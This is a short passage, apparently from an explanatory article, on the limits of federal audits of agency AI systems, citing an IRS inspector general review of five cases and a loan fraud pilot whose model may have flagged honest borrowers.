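Audits also have limits. The IRS inspector general looked at five cases, too few to estimate how many of the agency's systems lack test records. Audits come late, too, and the loan fraud pilot had been under contract for eight months before the advisory appeared. Both federal audits, as FedScoop describes them, dealt with documents, labels and procedures. An auditor who also investigated a sample of flagged loans could estimate how many honest borrowers the agency's model had flagged.
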